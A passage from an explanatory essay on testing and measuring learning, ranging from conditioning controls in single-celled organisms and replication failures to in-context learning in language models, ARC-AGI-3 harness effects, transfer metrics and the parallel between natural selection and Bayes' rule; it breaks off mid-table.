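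The number of cells matters too. With 30 cells in each group, the standard error of the gap between the paired and unpaired groups in result A is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 30 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.12

or 12 points. A gap of 30 points would be fairly convincing, but a gap of 15 could easily be chance. Even this assumes that the cells respond independently, which is doubtful if they share a dish.

Comparison with an unpaired group can exaggerate how much the paired group has learned. If the strong tap never comes soon after the weak one, the weak tap may come to signal safety, and the cells will then respond to it less than they otherwise would. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Rescorla proposed a random control, in which the important event is just as likely whether or not the neutral one has just happened, so the neutral event does not predict the important one.

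Experiments in which an action is supposed to bring a reward need a different control. In 1940 the psychologist J. W. French found that *Paramecium*, another single-celled pond organism, got faster at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming downwards. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, describe a later test in which Hinkle and Wood used *Stentor* and put the exit at the top. The cells still swam downwards more and more often, so escape probably did not cause the change in their behaviour.

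### Gelber's *Paramecium*

Beatrice Gelber began training *Paramecium* around 1950 as a graduate student in psychology at Indiana University. She wanted to know whether *Paramecium*, which eats bacteria, would learn to approach a wire that had carried them. As Gershman and colleagues describe it, she repeatedly dipped a wire into a small culture, coating the wire with bacteria on every third dip. She then dipped a clean wire and counted the cells that clung to it. More cells clung than before training, and more than in an untrained culture. In a second experiment, cells that had encountered only a clean wire showed no such change.

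She later found that the cells still responded three hours after training if she had spaced the trials out, but not if she had run them close together, a pattern also seen in bees and people. *Paramecium* can go through two reproductive cycles in that time, so some of the cells she tested may have been descendants of the ones she trained.

Neither comparison group in Gelber's first two experiments had received bacteria, and critics focused on this. The psychologist Donald Jensen argued that bacteria had come off the wire and stayed in the fluid nearby, so the cells were simply going where the food was. He found many bacteria close to the wire after training and few further away. Gelber answered that she stirred the fluid between trials, and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she had. Jensen thought her stirring was too gentle.

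Katz and Deterline then repeated her experiment and got her main result, but the effect disappeared when they stirred the culture vigorously before a final test. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* interprets this as support for Jensen but allows that the stirring could have erased something the cells had learned. Gelber had also found that the cells ignored the wire when she tested them in the dark, which suggested that they recognised it by sight rather than by traces of food. But Katz and Deterline reproduced her effect when they ran the whole experiment in the dark.

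Gershman and colleagues reinterpret the stirring test using Rescorla's work. Stirring spread the bacteria everywhere, so the wire no longer predicted food, and animals also stop responding to a signal that no longer predicts anything. Their conclusion that Gelber convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning seems too strong, because animals usually need repeated experience to discover that a signal has become useless, and these cells had only the short time between the stirring and the test.

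A better experiment would test whether the change was in the cells or in the dish by moving trained cells into clean fluid and putting untrained cells into the fluid they had left. If the trained cells had learned, they would keep their changed behaviour in the clean fluid, whereas leftover food would attract the untrained cells. There is also better evidence that *Paramecium* can learn. In 1979 Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid trained it to respond to a vibration that came before an electric shock, and found no learning in a random control group. Some of the learning lasted for 24 hours. However, Gershman and colleagues note that studies using shock or heat have given inconsistent results overall.

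### *Stentor* and the weak tap

Gershman and colleagues at Harvard later ran a conditioning experiment on *Stentor*, released as a bioRxiv preprint in 2026. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the team gave dishes containing a few dozen cells a weak tap, then a strong one a second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. The cells' response to the weak tap at first grew, then declined as the pairs continued.

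If the weak tap had become a warning, we would expect the response to grow. The decline could be habituation, with the cells getting used to both taps. In Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам*, Gershman says that the rise doesn't occur when cells receive only the weak tap. So the strong tap matters, but this doesn't rule out sensitisation, because in the invented results above the weak-tap group looked the same whether or not the cells had learned an association. Refractor's account doesn't mention a group that received the two taps at unrelated times.

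Such a group would be awkward to run with *Stentor*, because a cell takes about 45 seconds to stretch out again after contracting and cannot show a response to a weak tap until then. The experimenter would have to wait at least 45 seconds between the strong tap and the next weak one, and would have to space out the pairs in the other group to match. Until somebody makes this comparison and finds a difference, sensitisation remains a simpler explanation.

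### An amoeba that slows down on time

Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, tested whether a cell could learn an interval of time. Blue light makes the fluid inside an amoeba flow more slowly. They exposed 21 amoebae, one at a time, to four bursts of light separated by dark periods of fixed length. Then they left each cell in the dark and measured the flow at the times when the next three bursts would have come. At the first of these times, the median speed fell from 23 to 16 micrometres per second and then partly recovered. It did not fall significantly at the second or third.

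They counted a cell as slowing down if its lowest speed in a 20-second window was more than 20% below its typical speed just before the window. By this test, 19 of the 21 cells slowed down at the first missing burst. But the test is easy to pass, since the lowest speed in any window is likely to be well below the typical speed. In their data, five cells passed it during one undisturbed period before the light began and eight during another, though both numbers are far below 19.

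The main alternative to learning is an after-effect, in which one burst of light sets off a slowdown some time later. The researchers gave different cells dark periods of 60 to 100 seconds, and the cells slowed down about equally often whatever the length. This counts against an after-effect with a fixed delay, though there were too few cells to compare the intervals statistically. The scoring was also not blind. The natural control would be a group that received light at irregular times, since those cells would have no interval to learn.

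### When results don't repeat

In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings could learn an association. They grew each seedling at the base of a Y-shaped tube. For three days, they used a fan to blow air from one arm before shining blue light from the same arm for some plants and from the opposite arm for others. They then tested the plants with only the fan. About two-thirds grew into the arm where the wind predicted light, even though the light had last shone in the other. Using both arrangements was a good control, because plants that were simply attracted to moving air would have grown into the wrong arm in one of them.

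Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and with scorers who did not know how each plant had been trained. In 2020, he reported no sign that the fan affected where trained plants grew. Gagliano and colleagues replied that his protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. They may be right, but the original claim still depends on the original experiment, and Markel's larger, blinded study is better evidence.

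Failed replications can also mislead. Early in the twentieth century, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that *Stentor roeseli* responded to repeated irritation with a series of different avoidance behaviours. Later researchers used a different species of *Stentor* and could not reproduce this, and most experts stopped believing it. In 2019, biologists tested *S. roeseli* again and confirmed much of what Jennings had described.

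A laboratory can also fail to reproduce its own result. The worm *C. elegans* is normally attracted to the smell of butanone. Tasnim, Liu and Jose (2025), in *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, exposed hungry worms to butanone for an hour without food, then put them in small arenas with butanone at one end. They used eight arenas per treatment, usually with more than 100 worms in each. In the first seven trials, the worms moved away from the smell, and the averages of trained and untrained worms differed by 4 to 17 times the spread within a group. Worms given food during the exposure stayed attracted to butanone, as expected if the hungry worms had learned to connect the smell with hunger.

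In the next seven trials the results ranged from avoidance to increased attraction. The team tried new agar, new butanone, a fresh stock of worms, different bacteria and a second experimenter, but nothing restored the original effect. Untrained worms still behaved as usual, so the arena was working.

Tasnim and colleagues counted nine trials with learned avoidance and five without, and a statistical test showed no significant departure from random order. But with only 14 trials, that test would have detected only an extremely lopsided pattern. The first seven trials were all successes, which would happen only about 1% of the time if nine successes and five failures came in random order. That figure slightly exaggerates the case against chance, because we picked out the pattern after seeing the results. It seems more likely that some condition changed without anyone noticing, one of the possibilities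 they raise. Seven successes in a row in one laboratory had not been enough to identify what the effect depended on.

### Language models and the boundary of the learner

A language model can be tested in the same way. Suppose an investigator invents a rule that sorts objects into "blicks" and "daxes". With no examples, the model gets half of the answers right by guessing. With 20 labelled examples in its input, it gets 90% right on new objects. The regularity is the link between objects and labels, and the response is accuracy. Whether the model has learned depends on where the investigator draws the boundary:

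| Boundary of the learner | What changed | What remains in a new session | Did it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing | Nothing new | No |
| The weights and the current input | The input, and the activity that the model computes from it | Nothing, once the input is cleared | Yes, for one session |
| The weights, the input and a store of notes | The notes as well | The notes, until someone deletes them | Yes, for as long as it keeps and uses them |

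An obvious objection to the second boundary is that it counts the training examples as part of the learner. A rat's training comes from outside and leaves a trace in the rat, whereas the model can still access its examples during the test. But the model has to infer the rule from those examples before it can label a new object, and a stored list of examples cannot do that alone.

Control groups are easy to run. The investigator can create the equivalent of an unpaired group by shuffling the labels, so that the model receives the same objects and labels but the labels no longer depend on the objects. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues did something similar with 12 models, replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and performance hardly fell. Much of the benefit of the examples seemed to come from showing the model what kind of task it was doing, which resembles sensitisation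 more than association. But in 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that positive film reviews were marked negative, for example. The reversal had little effect on small models' answers, while large models tended to answer with the reversed labels. This suggests that the pairing itself affected the answers, at least in the large models.

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), Adrian de Wynter argues that in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning, and he tested how well it works in a large set of experiments. He tried to account for memorised answers, the wording of the prompt, and differences between the examples and the test items. Models improved with examples, and with enough of them, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt mattered little. But accuracy varied a lot between formally similar tasks, and models had trouble when the test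 items differed from the examples, especially when he prompted them to reason step by step. He concludes that in-context learning is real learning but generalises poorly.

Others have questioned whether fixed weights matter as much as they seem to. In *Learning without training* (2025), Benoit Dherin and colleagues showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, adding examples to the input has the same effect on a layer of the network as changing its weights. Suppose that part of the network multiplies an incoming signal *a* by a weight *W*, and that the examples change the signal to *a* + *d*. The output is then *W*(*a* + *d*). We would get the same output by leaving the signal alone and adding *Wd*/*a* to the weight. If *W* = 2, *a* = 3 and *d* = 1.5, the output with examples is 2 × 4.5 = 9, and so is the output with no examples and a weight of 3. (In a real network *a* and *d* are lists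 of numbers and *W* is a table of them, but the idea is the same.)

This is a good argument that a network with fixed weights need not always treat a question in the same way. It is a weaker argument that the network learns, if learning has to leave a trace, because the equivalent change in weights is different for each new question and disappears when the examples are removed. The algebra also works for irrelevant text, so it can't be used to tell a useful lesson from a distraction.

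Learning that lasts between sessions needs either a memory outside the network or a change to the weights. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tried an outside memory in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), which let models write notes for themselves and read them when they met later problems. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, initially solved about 10% of the puzzles. After it found a short Python program that solved them and saved it in its notes, it solved 99%.

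The model and its notes together learned under the functional definition, because experience with earlier puzzles changed how they handled later ones. The model wrote the program itself, which weakens the possible objection that the program solved the puzzles and the model merely looked it up, much as the arcade chicken pecked where the light flashed. Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories, take a stricter view of memory in general and regard very long inputs as a workaround for missing memory. If H.M. had kept a perfect diary, his doctors would still have said that he couldn't form new memories, although he and his diary together might have coped much better.

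An investigator can locate the change by moving the notes, as one could have moved Gelber's cells. If a fresh copy of the model does just as well the first time it reads the notes, they contain everything that was learned. If the original model does badly without them, it retained nothing itself. This must be the result when the weights are fixed and the input is cleared.

Changing a network's weights stores what it learns in the network itself, but it can damage what the network already knew. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on new facts and then tested it on an existing set of general-knowledge questions. Its score on these questions fell by 89% when they adjusted all the weights, but by 11% when they adjusted only a small, selected part of a specially built memory layer. The model learned the new facts equally well both ways. A retention test for such a system therefore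 has to cover what it knew before the training as well as what it was taught.

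## Measuring how quickly and how widely a system learns

Once a pond cell and a language model have both passed a test for learning, comparing them requires measuring how fast each one learns, how long the learning lasts and how far it carries over to other problems. The usual measures often give conflicting results.

Suppose learners A and B each practise a new kind of puzzle for ten trials. A improves from 60% correct to 90%, and B from 20% to 85%. A has the higher final score, but B gained 65 points and A only 30. B also gained a slightly larger share of the points available to it, 65 of 80 (81%) compared with A's 30 of 40 (75%).

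If each trial removes the same share of the remaining errors, we can also work out a learning rate. A's errors fell from 40% to 10%, so the rate is 1 − (10/40)^(1/10), or about 13% per trial. B's errors fell from 80% to 15%, which gives about 15%. B's rate is higher, but A reaches 80% correct on the fifth trial and B only on the ninth.

| Measure | A | B | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final performance | 90% | 85% | How much the learner knew at the start |
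| Gain | 30 points | 65 points | How much room the learner had to improve |
| Share of possible gain | 75% | 81% | That the last few points may be the hardest |
| Learning rate | 13% per trial | 15% per trial | Sudden jumps, since it assumes a smooth curve |
| Trials to reach 80% | 5 | 9 | A head start, and the choice of 80% as the criterion |

Someone who only needs the puzzles solved should choose A. The rate and the share of possible gain are usually better for studying learning, though both become unreliable near the top of the scale. For example, a learner who goes from 98% to 99% has made half of the possible gain, perhaps through one lucky guess.

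Measuring retention requires a second test after a delay. If A scores 65% a month later and B scores 80%, A has kept 5 of the 30 points it gained and B has kept 60 of its 65. Such a test can even reverse the ranking from training. Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, points out that most habituation experiments fail to separate what an animal has learned from how it is responding at the time. Animals usually respond less during training if the stimuli come close together. But when the psychologist Michael Davis gave all his rats the same test afterwards, the ones trained with widely spaced stimuli responded less, so they had habituated more.

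The amount of data also matters, because a "trial" could be one puzzle or a thousand. For a language model, the count should include any similar puzzles in its training data.

### Averages and individuals

A learning curve usually shows the average of a group, and that average can have a shape that no individual member's curve has. For example, ten cells might each contract at every tap until they suddenly stop, the first after one tap, the second after two, and so on. The average response would fall steadily by 10 percentage points per tap, even though each cell stopped abruptly.

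In 2004 Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam reported that in several standard experiments on pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice, the group curves rose gradually, while individual animals often went from untrained to well-trained behaviour in something like a single step. They concluded that researchers cannot estimate the rate of learning from a group average, and recommended recording when each animal starts to respond. *Slow or sudden*, a review of the subject, quotes the psychologist Krechevsky making the same complaint about group averages in the 1930s.

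Individual learning curves aren't always steps, however. Justin Harris fitted curves to data from individual rats learning to approach a food tray, and found that responding often began late but rose fairly gradually. A model in which learning grows steadily, and shows in behaviour only above a threshold, fitted the data as well as a more flexible curve. An abrupt change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence of an abrupt change in the underlying learning.

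People's learning combines gradual improvement with abrupt changes. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analysed 25,280 curves from people practising four cognitive tasks, with 500 measurements per curve. A series of smooth pieces fitted the curves better than a single smooth curve. Performance typically dipped where two pieces met and then rose above its earlier level, as we would expect if people were switching to a better strategy that took practice. A gain score taken during a dip would make such a switch look like a failure to learn.

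### Faster relearning in *Stentor*

In *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) set out to measure learning cell by cell. Earlier studies of *Stentor* had used a few dozen cells, too few for reliable estimates when each cell either contracts or doesn't and the outcome depends heavily on chance.

A device under the dish tapped it 60 times, paused, then tapped it another 60 times. The taps came one, two or three minutes apart, and the pause lasted one, two, three or five hours, making 12 conditions. Each condition had 100 cells, and each cell received 120 taps, for a total of 144,000 responses. The team scored the videos by hand and used only cells that stayed anchored throughout.

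They then fitted a curve to each cell's chance of contracting in each series. It was a Hill curve, which biochemists use to describe how enzymes and receptors respond to different doses. A common way to write a falling Hill curve is

*p*(*s*) = *a* + (*i* − *a*) / (1 + (*s*/*K*)ⁿ)

where *p*(*s*) is the chance of contracting at tap *s*, *i* is the starting level, *a* is the level at which the response settles, *K* is the number of taps it takes to get halfway down, and *n* sets how abrupt the fall is. Suppose a cell starts at 90%, settles at 10% and gets halfway at tap 11. If *n* is 1, its chance of contracting falls from 62% at tap 6 to 43% at tap 16. If *n* is 12, it falls from 90% to 11% over the same taps.

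With taps a minute apart and an hour's rest, the estimate of *n* in the first series was 11.6, so individual cells changed abruptly. A typical cell took 11 taps to get halfway, but under the model, 95% of cells took between about 3 and 27. Because the cells varied this much, the average for the whole dish declined gradually.

The team was mainly interested in potentiation, or faster habituation the second time. After the hour's rest, the typical starting response was 70% of what it had been in the first series, and cells got halfway down in 36% fewer taps. But the cells may not have fully recovered, and a cell that begins the second series at 60% instead of 90% will reach 30% sooner even if it learns no faster.

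Measuring halfway from each series' starting level removes part of the problem. To deal with the rest, the team plotted how fast the response was falling against how high it was at that moment. If incomplete recovery were the whole explanation, the plot for the second series would lie on top of the plot for the first but start at a lower response level. The plots differed in all 12 conditions. The team concluded that *Stentor* has a second, slower memory, which doesn't show in the response itself but affects how quickly the response changes next time.

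One of the two reviewers, who had also seen potentiation in *Stentor*, had already suspected incomplete recovery and called the result very strong. The same reviewer asked why the plot for taps two minutes apart with an hour's rest looked odd. The team replied that the fitted *n* for the second series was below 1 in that condition, so the curve started with a slope, while the other curves started flat. The other reviewer found the analysis of potentiation hard to follow. The team has promised to explain it better and to be more cautious about how potentiation fades, but has not yet revised the preprint.

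That reply points to a weakness in the method. A Hill curve with *n* above 1 always starts flat, but a half-recovered cell might resume in the middle of its decline, where the response is falling quickly. The fitted curve would then begin with a flat stretch the cell never went through, and the two plots would differ even without a second memory. Comparing cells gives better evidence. If incomplete recovery caused the faster relearning, the cells that had recovered least should have sped up most, but the team found no significant correlation between the two (−0.07).

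The team did find that cells that were slow the first time sped up more (a correlation of −0.51), and interpreted this as a sign of the second memory. But a cell's speed-up is its second *K* divided by its first, so any error in the first *K* shifts the speed-up in the opposite direction. Noise could therefore account for some of the correlation. As a more direct test, the team suggests interrupting a series, somehow restoring the cells' full response, and seeing whether they still habituate faster when the taps resume.

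### Counting trials or counting time

*Stentor* needed a similar number of taps for its response to fall halfway whether the taps came one, two or three minutes apart (11.0, 11.8 and 13.1 taps). This took about 11, 24 and 39 minutes respectively, so learning was much faster in elapsed time when the taps were closer together.

In mice learning about rewards, the opposite happened. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone shortly before giving them a drop of sugar water, and counted the trials until the mice began to lick at the tone. Different groups waited for different times between one reward and the next tone:

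| Wait between trials | Average trials to learn | Trials × wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

The last column ignores the few seconds that each trial takes, and the averages exclude three mice that showed no sign of learning. With waits of 30 seconds to 10 minutes, the mice needed about an hour and a half of training to learn, regardless of how many rewards they got. Mice with one-minute waits received ten times as many rewards as those with ten-minute waits but learned no sooner. The rule did not hold for one-hour waits, where it predicted that mice would need 1.3 trials to learn.

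Having fewer trials a day doesn't seem to explain why the mice with long waits learned more per trial. It could have left them thirstier or given them more nights to consolidate each lesson, but when Burke and colleagues gave another group only six trials a day, a minute apart, these mice learned as slowly per trial as the original one-minute group. Keeping the mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes made no significant difference. The number of sounds didn't explain the difference either, because mice with ten-minute waits still learned quickly when other tones filled the gaps. Mice that got chocolate milk between trials also learned quickly, in about 12 trials, so the time between rewards of the same kind seems to matter more than the time between rewards in general.

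The spacing of training trials can seriously distort comparisons of learners by trials to criterion. Two groups of ordinary mice differed tenfold on this measure solely because their trials were spaced differently. If one laboratory trained mice with one minute between trials and another trained rats with ten, the rats would seem to be much better learners. Investigators can reduce this risk by training both kinds of learner at several spacings and reporting both the number of trials and the time taken, though spacing is only one of the difficulties in comparing species fairly.

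The *Stentor* and mouse experiments are too different to establish that learning depends on the number of events in cells but on elapsed time in mice. The *Stentor* experiment involved habituation, not rewards, and varied the spacing only threefold, while the mouse rule held over a twentyfold range.

### Two formal measures of intelligence

All these measures describe performance on one task, whereas intelligence requires breadth. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that covers every environment a computer could simulate:

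Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, that gives the agent observations and rewards. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that would produce it. This *K* is unrelated to the *K* in the Hill curve. The Σ means that we add up the results for all environments.

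The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth, so doing well in one of the first kind counts as much as doing well in 1,024 of the second. The measure captures learning indirectly, because nobody tells the agent which environment it is in and it has to find out to do well in many of them.

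No one can calculate this number exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure can find the shortest program for each. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness estimated it by testing agents on randomly generated short programs, but these cover only a tiny sample of the possible environments.

A worse difficulty is that *K* depends on the choice of programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment, so a chess program scores higher. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015 that the choice of language can change the results so much that the measure is entirely subjective. The measure also ignores prior knowledge, so an agent with the right responses to the simplest environments built in could score well without learning anything.

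Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition addresses this last problem. His full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training, but for one task and one course it comes down to

contribution to intelligence = *w* × θ × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

*w* is how much we value skill at the task, and θ is the level of skill the system reached. *GD* is the generalisation difficulty, or how much of a good solution the training did not already provide. *P* is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and *E* is the relevant information it got from experience. *GD*, *P* and *E* are shares of the information in a full solution. Suppose two programs reach the same skill on a task where *GD* is 0.6. If the first had *P* = 0.1 and *E* = 0.3, its ratio of *GD* to *P* + *E* is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the second had *P* = 0.3 and *E* = 0.7, its ratio is 0.6/1 = 0.6.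 The first program's ratio is two and a half times as high because it reached the same skill with less prior knowledge and experience.

Chollet defines these quantities using shortest programs, so his measure can't be computed exactly either. There is also no practical way to measure *P* by inspecting an animal or a neural network. Someone has to choose the tasks and their values, and a different choice could change the ranking, as a different programming language could in Legg and Hutter's measure. Dividing by *P* is also debatable, since an animal born with useful knowledge scores lower than one that reached the same skill without it.

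### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 turn Chollet's idea into something people can measure. Their designers try to keep *P* low by making the games new and giving no instructions, and they use the number of actions as a rough measure of *E*. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the rule at the launch in March 2026 was

score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)²

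with a maximum of 1. The human number came from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time, and later levels counted for more. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI scored 25%. If it needed 100, it scored 1%. Squaring the ratio makes it very costly to find the answer by trying everything.

Scores have risen quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
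| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A later revision of the paper that introduced the games lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the top scorer at launch, with 0.50%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation also observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, in its own shorthand.

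The same model scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. GPT-5.6 Sol had benefited from similar settings in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official set-up had been discarding that model's reasoning after every action.

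More reasoning did not make up for the lost memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The test therefore measures a model together with its memory, and what counts as part of the learner differs between the two harnesses. It seems wrong to dismiss the higher score as a trick. Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, objects to harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. A person playing the games doesn't forget their reasoning after every move either. The Standard harness is still the better choice for comparing models from different companies, because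 it treats them alike. Astra's 99.9% isn't comparable with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the official set-up, though TNW admits that its launch coverage compared them.

Even the best-controlled score covers only part of Chollet's formula. The scoring doesn't penalise time spent reasoning between moves or account for what a model learned in training. Since the format became public in March, companies have also been able to train models on similar games, which would raise *P* without affecting the action count.

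### Transfer and forgetting

To find out whether learning one task helps with another, an investigator can teach several tasks in a row and test all of them after each stage. David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed measures of this kind for neural networks in 2017. Here are invented results for a network learning three tasks, on each of which guessing would give 50%:

| Stage | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
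|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After training on task 1 | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| After training on task 2 | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| After training on task 3 | 70% | 85% | 90% |

Forward transfer is how much earlier training helps with a task the network hasn't yet practised. Just before their own training, tasks 2 and 3 each stood 10 points above the untrained score:

((60 − 50) + (60 − 50)) / 2 = 10 points

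Backward transfer is how much later training changes performance on earlier tasks. It compares the final score on each task with the score just after the network trained on it:

((70 − 90) + (85 − 90)) / 2 = −12.5 points

Forgetting, in a version that Arslan Chaudhry and colleagues proposed in 2018, starts from the best score the network had reached on each task before the last stage:

((95 − 70) + (90 − 85)) / 2 = 15 points

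Forgetting is larger than the backward loss here because training on task 2 briefly improved performance on task 1. This improvement suggests that the first two tasks have something in common, but an investigator who looked only at the beginning and end would have missed it.

A network that learns nothing shows no forgetting, so these numbers mean little without the final scores. They also depend on the order of the tasks. Forward transfer, measured this way, does not capture the improvement of a learner that starts a new task no better than before but learns it in half the time. Harry Harlow studied this kind of improvement in his experiments on learning sets, in which monkeys got faster at each new problem of the same kind.

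The breadth of transfer depends on how different the tasks are, which people can easily misjudge. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's strategies didn't help with the second game, even though both games came from the same collection.

Claude Opus 5 is a less clear case. Its 30.2% in July was almost four times the previous record, and ARC Prize credited better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* also reports that the model improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits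 training on similar games, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

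## Checking whether two systems learn in the same way

Two systems can have the same learning curve for different reasons. A dish of *Stentor* habituates along a smooth curve because its cells change abruptly at different times, while a single neural network can produce a similar curve through many small changes to its weights. To find out whether two systems learn in the same way, an investigator has to compare the rules by which experience changes them.

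Ammann's table of how different systems learn is a starting point for checking whether two of them learn in the same way. She suggests that if we understand biological evolution better than cultural evolution, for example, we can use what we know about genes to decide what to look for in the spread of customs. She also warns that every analogy fails somewhere, and that researchers eventually have to support it with experiments or mathematics.

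She draws on Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, to say when an analogy can be trusted. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon argued that systems with different inner workings can do the same job in the same surroundings, which he called functional equivalence. This is possible if their behaviour depends on how their parts are organised and on only a few properties of the parts themselves. His example was that the power reaching his house from a nuclear station did not simulate power from a coal plant, because the same equations hold for both.

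Unlike electricity, learning may have no general laws, as Balkenius argues in *Biological Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. One of his examples is a 1966 experiment in which Garcia and Koelling gave rats either sweetened water or water accompanied by a flash and a noise. They then gave some of the rats in each group an electric shock and made the others ill. The rats that had drunk the water with the flash and noise learned to avoid it only if they had been shocked, and those that had drunk the sweetened water learned to avoid it only if they had been ill. The organisation was the same for all four groups, with a cue followed by something bad, but whether the rats learned to avoid the water depended on which cue was paired with which consequence.

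One general equation could still describe all four groups if each pairing had its own learning rate, near zero for taste and shock. But the equation wouldn't explain why the rates differ, which probably has to do with how rats' ancestors got poisoned. So the experiment doesn't rule out a shared rule, but it shows that such a rule can leave out why rats learn some pairings more easily than others.

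A reasonable procedure for testing an analogy is:

1. Name the parts of the two systems that correspond.
2. Write down how each system changes after one piece of experience.
3. Look for a translation that turns one rule into the other.
4. Look for conditions in which the translation fails.

### Natural selection and Bayes' rule

The clearest match is between natural selection and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. Suppose three types of organism make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a population, and leave an average of 1, 2 and 4 offspring each. These averages are their fitnesses. The discrete replicator equation, a basic model of selection, gives each type's share of the next generation:

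new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness

The mean fitness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9. The new shares are therefore 0.5/1.9, 0.6/1.9 and 0.8/1.9, or about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42.

Now suppose a friend has one of three bent coins, which land heads 20%, 40% and 80% of the time. You think the chances that she has each coin are 50%, 30% and 20%. She tosses it and gets heads. Bayes' rule is

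new probability = old probability × likelihood / overall probability of the evidence

The likelihood is the chance of heads with a given coin. The overall probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.38, and the new probabilities are again about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. Only the ratios matter, and 1 : 2 : 4 is the same as 0.2 : 0.4 : 0.8, so it makes no difference that a fitness can be greater than 1 and a probability can't.

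Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed this independently. Shalizi proved that when all of a Bayesian learner's hypotheses are wrong, probability still moves, under certain conditions, towards the hypotheses closest to the truth, much as selection moves a population towards the types with the highest long-run fitness. He reports that he first found his results through this analogy with evolution, so the analogy has already been useful in the way Ammann hopes.

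### Markets as learners

The same numbers also describe a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) studied a market in which everyone follows the Kelly rule, choosing stakes to maximise the long-run growth of their wealth. In effect, a Kelly bettor divides all her money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the probability she gives each.

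Suppose three bettors hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the money, and think the event has a 20%, 40% and 80% chance of happening, respectively. Supply and demand balance when the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth, which is 38 cents. The third bettor puts 80% of her 0.20, or 0.16, on "yes", which buys 0.16/0.38 = 0.42 contracts. If the event happens, she ends up with 42% of the money, and the first and second bettors end up with 26% and 32%.

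| | Population | Bayesian learner | Betting market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Types of organism | Hypotheses | Bettors |
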